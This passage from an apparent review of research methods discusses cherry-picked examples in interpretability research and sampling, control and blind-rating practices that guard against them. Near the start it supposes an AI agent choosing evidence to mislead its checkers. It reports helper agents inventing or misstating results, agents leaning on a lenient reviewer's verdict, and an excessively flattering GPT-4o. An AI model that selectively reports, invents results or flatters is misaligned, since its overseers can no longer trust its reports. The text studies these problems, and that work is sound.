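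An AI system could also choose evidence to mislead the people checking it, and its report might look the same as one based on honestly chosen evidence.

### What happens when people review AI-made research

Kamitani and Shirakawa cite an experiment in which reviewers who did not know the source mistook 32% of ChatGPT-written scientific abstracts for genuine ones. The experiment did not test whether reviewers could tell that a finding was wrong.

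Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide more relevant evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for the model. Neither was a standard interpretability question, though one agent searched a model's internals for signs that its data had changed. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

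Some criticisms concerned the choice of evidence. One reviewer wrote that the character traits under study "appear hand-picked". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. He called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

The agents had access to AI reviewing tools, which raised several of the same objections. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without redesigning the experiments. One tool was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its verdict in their final reports as important context.

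Kirgis et al., however, found no hidden or misrepresented results in the agents' final papers. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the tests failed, and they reported negative findings. Before the experiment, 7 of 11 colleagues had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick or search the data for significant results. Five times, a helper agent invented or misstated a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

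The experts in these reviews were able to spot hand-picked evidence, but under favourable conditions. They had spent months on the same questions, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and were reading prose that one of them called "dense and heavily hedged". An ordinary reviewer with a few hours and a well-written paper would have a harder job. The study covered only two papers, and reviewers who had answered the question their own way may have been less open to another approach.

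Research on persuasion suggests why a long report might be hard to resist. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations in which an AI system or a person tried to change someone's view of a policy or get them to donate to charity. Elite debaters shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

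The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had been coached against it. Across the study's groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had made things up.

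An agent's report can also contain many specific findings, and a reviewer may take their number as a sign of strength. But the participants in these conversations were members of the public with no data to check, and the AI systems were told to persuade them. Reviewers have expertise, can ask for the logs, and usually read a report instead of chatting with its author. The effects on policy views also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, though this helps little in reviewing, where people often decide soon after reading.

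None of these studies compared reviewers who saw evidence chosen by an agent with reviewers who saw a random sample of the same agent's results. That comparison would directly measure how much the agent's selection misleads people. The calculation for the BERT sets suggests that the difference could be large. An agent that inspects 20 sets for a meaningless unit will often find three with apparent patterns to show. If three sets were chosen at random, all three would show a pattern only 0.3% of the time (0.14³).

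### What agents make cheap

Agents also make it easier to run the checks that would expose such errors. A person who has spent months on a circuit is unlikely to redo the whole investigation on a network with random weights, but an agent that explained a head in 14 tool calls can repeat them on such a network. Kamitani and Shirakawa stress that this control has to go through the entire procedure, including the step where the agent picks its best examples. A control that only turned off the image generator, for instance, would miss the effect of selecting examples.

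Agents also make it easy to repeat an analysis. Haklay and colleagues ran every analysis several times, so they could report the average and spread of their agent's results. In a different field, predicting numbers from tables of data, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, had coding agents produce 467 candidate models in nine runs, with each attempt recorded. They checked the models on 157 tests that the agents had not used for development.

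Complete records are also easy to keep, since the software that runs an agent can save every request and result automatically, whereas people often leave no record of ideas they abandon. Kirgis and colleagues used these agent logs to find the five false reports from helper agents, and one of their agents wrote a single script that reproduces every result in its paper.

The records take a long time to read. At one minute per tool call, a person would need more than 100 hours to read all 6,382 of the circuit agent's calls, but less than two hours to read a random sample of 100. If the agent's write-ups misdescribed 5% of the calls, the sample would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one misdescribed call.

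## Which sampling and reporting practices guard against chosen examples?

Someone who reads a random sample of an agent's tool calls doesn't have to rely on the agent's choice of highlights. Researchers can give their readers the same protection by choosing at random which units to show. A random sample can still mislead if it comes from the wrong collection or if the person rating it knows which answer the researchers hope for. The table lists eight practices in the order a researcher would use them.

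| Practice | Error it prevents | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Define the population of units | Dropping awkward units without telling readers | A population that someone picked because it looked good |
| Sample units at random | Presenting the best units as typical | A few unusual units that matter a lot |
| Show examples from every activation range | Labels that fit only the strongest activations | Inputs missing from the dataset |
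| Hold back data for testing labels | Circular analysis | Quirks shared by both parts of the data |
| Mix in controls | Crediting a unit with patterns that raters see anywhere | Causes that the controls don't cover |
| Blind the raters | Generous ratings for the favoured method | Mistakes that all raters make |
| Report failures | Success counts without a total | Attempts that nobody recorded |
| Print the success rate beside a showcase example | Readers taking the showcase as typical | Ratings that were wrong to begin with |

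These checks mainly test whether a label fits a unit's activations, so a unit can pass them all and still play no part in the network's answers. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* raises the possibility that an autoencoder's features, which are learned from a network's activations, reflect patterns in the text that the network never uses. To test this, the researchers set features to zero while the network ran. Removing a feature for Arabic script made the network worse at predicting Arabic text. They published the results of such removals for every feature, not only the ones they discussed.

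### Choosing the population

A researcher has to define the set of units a claim covers before sampling from it. The main results in *Towards Monosemanticity* concern 4,096 features that one autoencoder found in a one-layer language model. The researchers excluded 168 "dead" features, which activated on none of 100 million examples, and 292 that activated on fewer than one example in a million and had other unusual properties, leaving 3,636 features.

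If 80% of the 3,636 included features were interpretable and none of the excluded ones were, the rate for the whole autoencoder would be 71%. Leaving out dead features is reasonable, since they do nothing, but leaving out very rare ones is more debatable because they could represent rare concepts. The researchers reported both counts, so readers can calculate either rate.

Sampling features at random can't correct for how someone chose the autoencoder. Anthropic's researchers trained many autoencoders, guided partly by whether the features seemed interpretable on inspection. That is a sensible way to develop a method, but the resulting features will probably look more interpretable than those of an autoencoder that nobody tuned this way.

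Circuit research has a similar problem because it usually starts from a behaviour that somebody picked, such as completing the sentence about Mary and John. Even a perfect explanation of that behaviour reveals little about how many others researchers could explain.

### Drawing the sample

The researcher should draw the units by chance before looking at any of them. The size of the sample then limits what she can claim. Suppose she draws 50 features and judges 40 of them interpretable. Her best estimate for the population is 80%, but another 50 features would probably give a somewhat different number. A 95% interval is a range calculated so that, over many such samples, it contains the true rate about 95% of the time. For a share p out of n units, one standard version (the Wilson interval) has the limits

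(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 40 out of 50, the interval is about 67% to 89%. "Most features are interpretable" is therefore a safe summary of her sample, but "four out of five" is more precise than the data allow. With 160 out of 200, the interval would narrow to about 74% to 85%.

A sample with no failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a share f of all features are uninterpretable, the chance that a random sample of 30 contains none of them is (1 − f)³⁰. That chance is 21% when f is 5% and drops to 5% only when f reaches 9.5%, so finding no failures in 30 features still allows a failure rate of nearly 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 features without a failure.

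Simple random sampling gives every unit equal weight, though some matter much more than others. Suppose 90 of an autoencoder's 100 features have clear meanings, but the other ten are active so often that they produce 60% of all the activation. A random sample would correctly suggest that 90% of features are interpretable, but those features account for only 40% of the activation. A researcher can report both figures, or draw a second sample in which more active features are more likely to be selected.

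Anthropic published examples for every feature in 90 autoencoders, which let readers do their own sampling. Its browser can sort the features randomly or by measures such as their highest activation, and the researchers encouraged readers to use the random order for an unbiased sample. Publishing everything, as was done with the full set of GoogLeNet images for feature visualization, keeps researchers from choosing which examples readers can see. But most readers will probably see only the examples in the paper, so it should include a random sample too.

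### Covering every activation range and holding data back

Anthropic's Arabic feature shows why a reader needs to see weak activations as well as strong ones. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. That share rises to 98% where the activation is above 5 and falls to 25% where the feature is barely active. A list of top examples would have shown almost nothing but Arabic.

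The researchers split the range from zero to the feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. This gives strong activations as much space as weak ones, though weak ones are usually much more common. Readers can see how the feature's meaning changes with activation strength, but they would get a wrong idea of what it usually responds to. To show what it usually responds to, examples have to be sampled in proportion to how often each activation strength occurs.

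A feature's label needs to be tested on examples that weren't used to write it. Anthropic's Claude wrote a label for each feature from some examples, then used the label to predict the feature's activations on 60 others, each nine tokens long. Half of the 60 came from across the feature's range of activations, and the researchers weighted the results to correct for including so many active examples.

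In another test, Claude used the label to predict which tokens the feature makes more likely as the next word. Half of the candidates were the tokens that the feature promotes most and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons. The test is demanding because Claude wrote the label from text that activates the feature, then had to predict the feature's effect on the output.

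New examples from the same collection of text can still share its quirks, as happened with neuron 221 in BERT, so researchers should also test a neuron's label on another collection.

### What a control rate does to a result

Raters see patterns in some meaningless material, so a success rate needs a control. A researcher with 40 interpretable features out of 50 could mix in 50 units she knows to be meaningless and have raters judge all 100 the same way.

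Suppose raters call 40 of 50 real features interpretable. If they also call 10 of 50 controls interpretable, the real features lead by 60 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 42 to 72 points. That is strong evidence that the real features are more interpretable than the controls. If the raters call 35 of the controls interpretable, the lead is only 10 points, and the interval runs from 7 points behind to 26 points ahead, so the same 40 out of 50 is hardly any evidence of a difference.

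She can also estimate what share of the features are meaningful. If raters recognize every meaningful feature, see a pattern in a share c of the meaningless ones, and call a share r of the whole sample interpretable, then the meaningful share is (r − c) ÷ (1 − c). When r is 80%, a control rate c of 20% gives 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75%, and a control rate of 70% gives 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or about 33%.

The right control depends on the claim. An 80% success rate would be far above the BERT annotators' 14% for random sentences, but it would not show that a method's directions are better than random ones, for which the annotators' rate was 82%. Attributing a result to the network's training requires another control, such as features from a network with random weights.

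Controls also help test whether a label fits. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* notes that the detection test is simple enough for human judges as well as language models. The test includes inactive passages as controls, because otherwise a judge who always answered yes would get a perfect score.

### A blind rating

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a blinded annotator scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. The score reflected how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and whether it agreed with the activations and with the tokens that the unit made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this threshold very subjective.

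The gap is too large to blame on a slight preference for features, but the rating has weaknesses. The only annotator was one of the paper's authors, and without a second, readers can't see how often two annotators would agree. The 412 scores cover only 162 units, and scores for the same unit tend to be similar, so the effective sample size is closer to 162. The medians also don't show how many features failed.

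Blinding can also fail if the examples reveal what kind of unit the annotator is rating. One of this model's neurons responds to both academic citations and Korean text, and an annotator who saw both could probably guess that it was a neuron.

Neurons can be meaningful too, so the rating shows that features are easier to interpret than neurons, but not that training produced the features. To test that, the researchers trained an autoencoder on a copy of the network with shuffled weights. Many of its features responded to a single word, such as "span" or "nature", and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. They said this was based on their own inspection and invited readers to look for themselves. Including these features in the blind rating would have been a better test, especially since label scores later failed to distinguish trained from random networks in larger models.

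### Paying strangers to check labels

Researchers can hire many people to rate labels at low cost, but they need to account for the raters' mistakes. For *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each rater saw a label and 15 pictures, and marked the pictures that showed the labelled concept. The researchers used these ratings to estimate the correlation between the concept's presence and a neuron's activation across the whole dataset, including pictures that activated the neuron weakly or not at all.

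Rating all 50,000 pictures for one label would have cost about $600, so the researchers had to sample. A uniform sample would contain few or no pictures of a rare concept. They used SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to guess which pictures contained the concept, and gave the most informative pictures a higher chance of selection. To keep the estimate unbiased, they gave pictures with a higher chance of selection less weight, so a picture with ten times its normal chance would get one tenth of the normal weight. Unlike with cherry-picking, the researchers knew how much they had favoured each picture and could correct for it.

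The raters were wrong about 23% of the time, which matters most for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 pictures show a lizard, a rater with that error rate who looked at all 50,000 would mark about 39 of the lizard pictures, but also about 11,500 pictures without a lizard.

*Beyond Top Activations* therefore combines several ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is to appear in a picture. If the prior for a lizard is 5% and two of three raters see one, a majority vote would count the picture as showing a lizard. But with a 23% error rate, the probability that it shows one is only about 15%. If all three raters see a lizard, the probability is about 66%.

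The conference abstract for *Beyond Top Activations* reports that the sampling method cut the pictures needed about 13-fold and the combined ratings cut the raters needed about threefold, for a total reduction of about 40-fold. The main study tested 1,000 labels, produced by five methods for 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. It used 180 pictures and three raters per label and cost $2,160. The researchers estimated that the same accuracy would otherwise have cost about $90,000.

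*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the first version of this work, reported a 13% error rate, a cost of $720 and a cost reduction of about 150 times, all more optimistic than the later figures. It measured the error rate on five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", while the later version used ten neurons. Easy cases may explain part of the difference, so the choice of examples can affect even a study of how to avoid chosen examples. In the first version, the researchers expected their estimates to be off by about 12% on average, so a true correlation of 0.20 would come out at about 0.18 or 0.22.

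The best labelling method, the only one designed to describe a neuron's whole activation range, reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Methods based on language models, including the MAIA agent, did no better than simpler ones, although they sometimes produced very accurate labels. A paper that showed only those labels would have made the language-model methods look superior.

The crowdsourced raters were not experts, so the researchers warn that the method may favour simple labels over ones that require special knowledge. The test also covers only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output.

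### Failures and showcase examples

A success rate is only useful if researchers include the failures. In Oikarinen and colleagues' 2025 version, MAIA produced no description on its first run for about 10 of the 100 neurons in one classifier and about 20 of the 100 in the other. The researchers ran it again on those neurons and reported doing so. If they had dropped the neurons instead, MAIA's score would have covered only the neurons it described on the first run.

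Researchers can include showcase examples in a paper if they explain how they chose them. *Towards Monosemanticity* examines four features in detail, one each for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits). The researchers call them "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", because a simple program can recognize each kind of text. They present these features as an existence proof and use the blind rating to assess typical ones.

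"Towards Monosemanticity" reports how well each feature's activity correlates with the output of a simple program meant to detect the same kind of text: 0.8 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. The paper attributes the low base64 figure mostly to the program, which also counts other strings of letters and digits. That may be right, and readers can judge for themselves because the paper includes the number.

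A two-sentence caption could disclose why an example was chosen and how often random features were interpretable, for example, "We chose this feature because it was easy to explain. Raters judged 40 of 50 random features interpretable (95% interval 67% to 89%), and 10 of 50 controls." Readers who remember little beyond the picture might still remember that it was chosen.

### A proposal for auditing

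Lan and colleagues argue that the field needs an organized way to audit its experiments, beyond ordinary peer review. They list four common pitfalls: illusions that fail on broader data, cherry-picking, missing sanity checks, and claims without interventions. To prevent cherry-picking, they advise researchers to "evaluate on random or full data slices and report negative cases".

They also propose a website where researchers could post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit in a paper, and revise them at any time. Guidelines would be based on what proves useful there. Another part of the system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that auditors could see which claims were affected if one of these failed. They cite precedents such as the reporting standard biologists use for microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at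 once.

The guideline on cherry-picking is a good start but very loose. A paper could comply by showing five random examples and one failure, which is compatible with almost any success rate. The guideline doesn't set a sample size or require an uncertainty interval, a control or blind raters. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines are high-level and expect more detailed ones to develop. They also insist that guidelines should not become checklists of correctness, partly because passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and they advise against trusting an audit system until people have tested it. Their position paper doesn't test whether such guidelines would improve research.

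### The dispute over curated examples

Critics think the field relies too heavily on hand-picked results. Lan and colleagues trace the warning about cherry-picking to Stephen Casper, who wants interpretability to adopt the rigour of engineering. In the AI Frontiers commentary, Dan Hendrycks writes that feature visualizations that are not cherry-picked often look abstract and strange, so it is hard to tell which concept they show. Critics also worry that if researchers judge methods by their best examples, they will tend to develop methods whose best examples look good, whatever the typical result.

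Hand-picking units may have exaggerated the usefulness of feature visualizations less than this suggests. In Borowski and colleagues' small first experiment, people did not do significantly better on hand-picked units than on random ones.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues argued that researchers should study a few examples closely, examining single neurons and their connections much as early microscopists examined cells. Their reason was that a young field has not yet agreed on what to measure. They also argued that claims about small circuits can be held to a strict test, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. They accepted that each claim would cover only a tiny part of the network's behaviour.

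If the curve detectors in InceptionV1 pass tests that they could have failed, they show that such features exist, even though Olah and colleagues picked them. *Zoom In* also makes openly speculative claims, such as that similar features and circuits form in different networks. A few chosen cases can make such general claims worth investigating, but they can't show how often the claims hold.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field as a whole but doesn't directly discuss curated examples. He thinks it is wiser to judge research claim by claim than to dismiss whole areas, and recalls that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end. He also lists practical successes, such as when Zeiler and Fergus used an interpretability method in 2013 to find a state-of-the-art image classifier.

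Potts says he still has no success story in AI safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals helped to find or fix it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

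Potts's advice to judge each claim separately suits the practices above, since a sample or a control always tests a particular claim. But his list of successes and Hendrycks's list of disappointments are both chosen examples. They show that interpretability research can lead to improvements and that its findings can fail, but not how often either happens. To find out, someone would have to check how many findings still hold in a random sample of published interpretability research.
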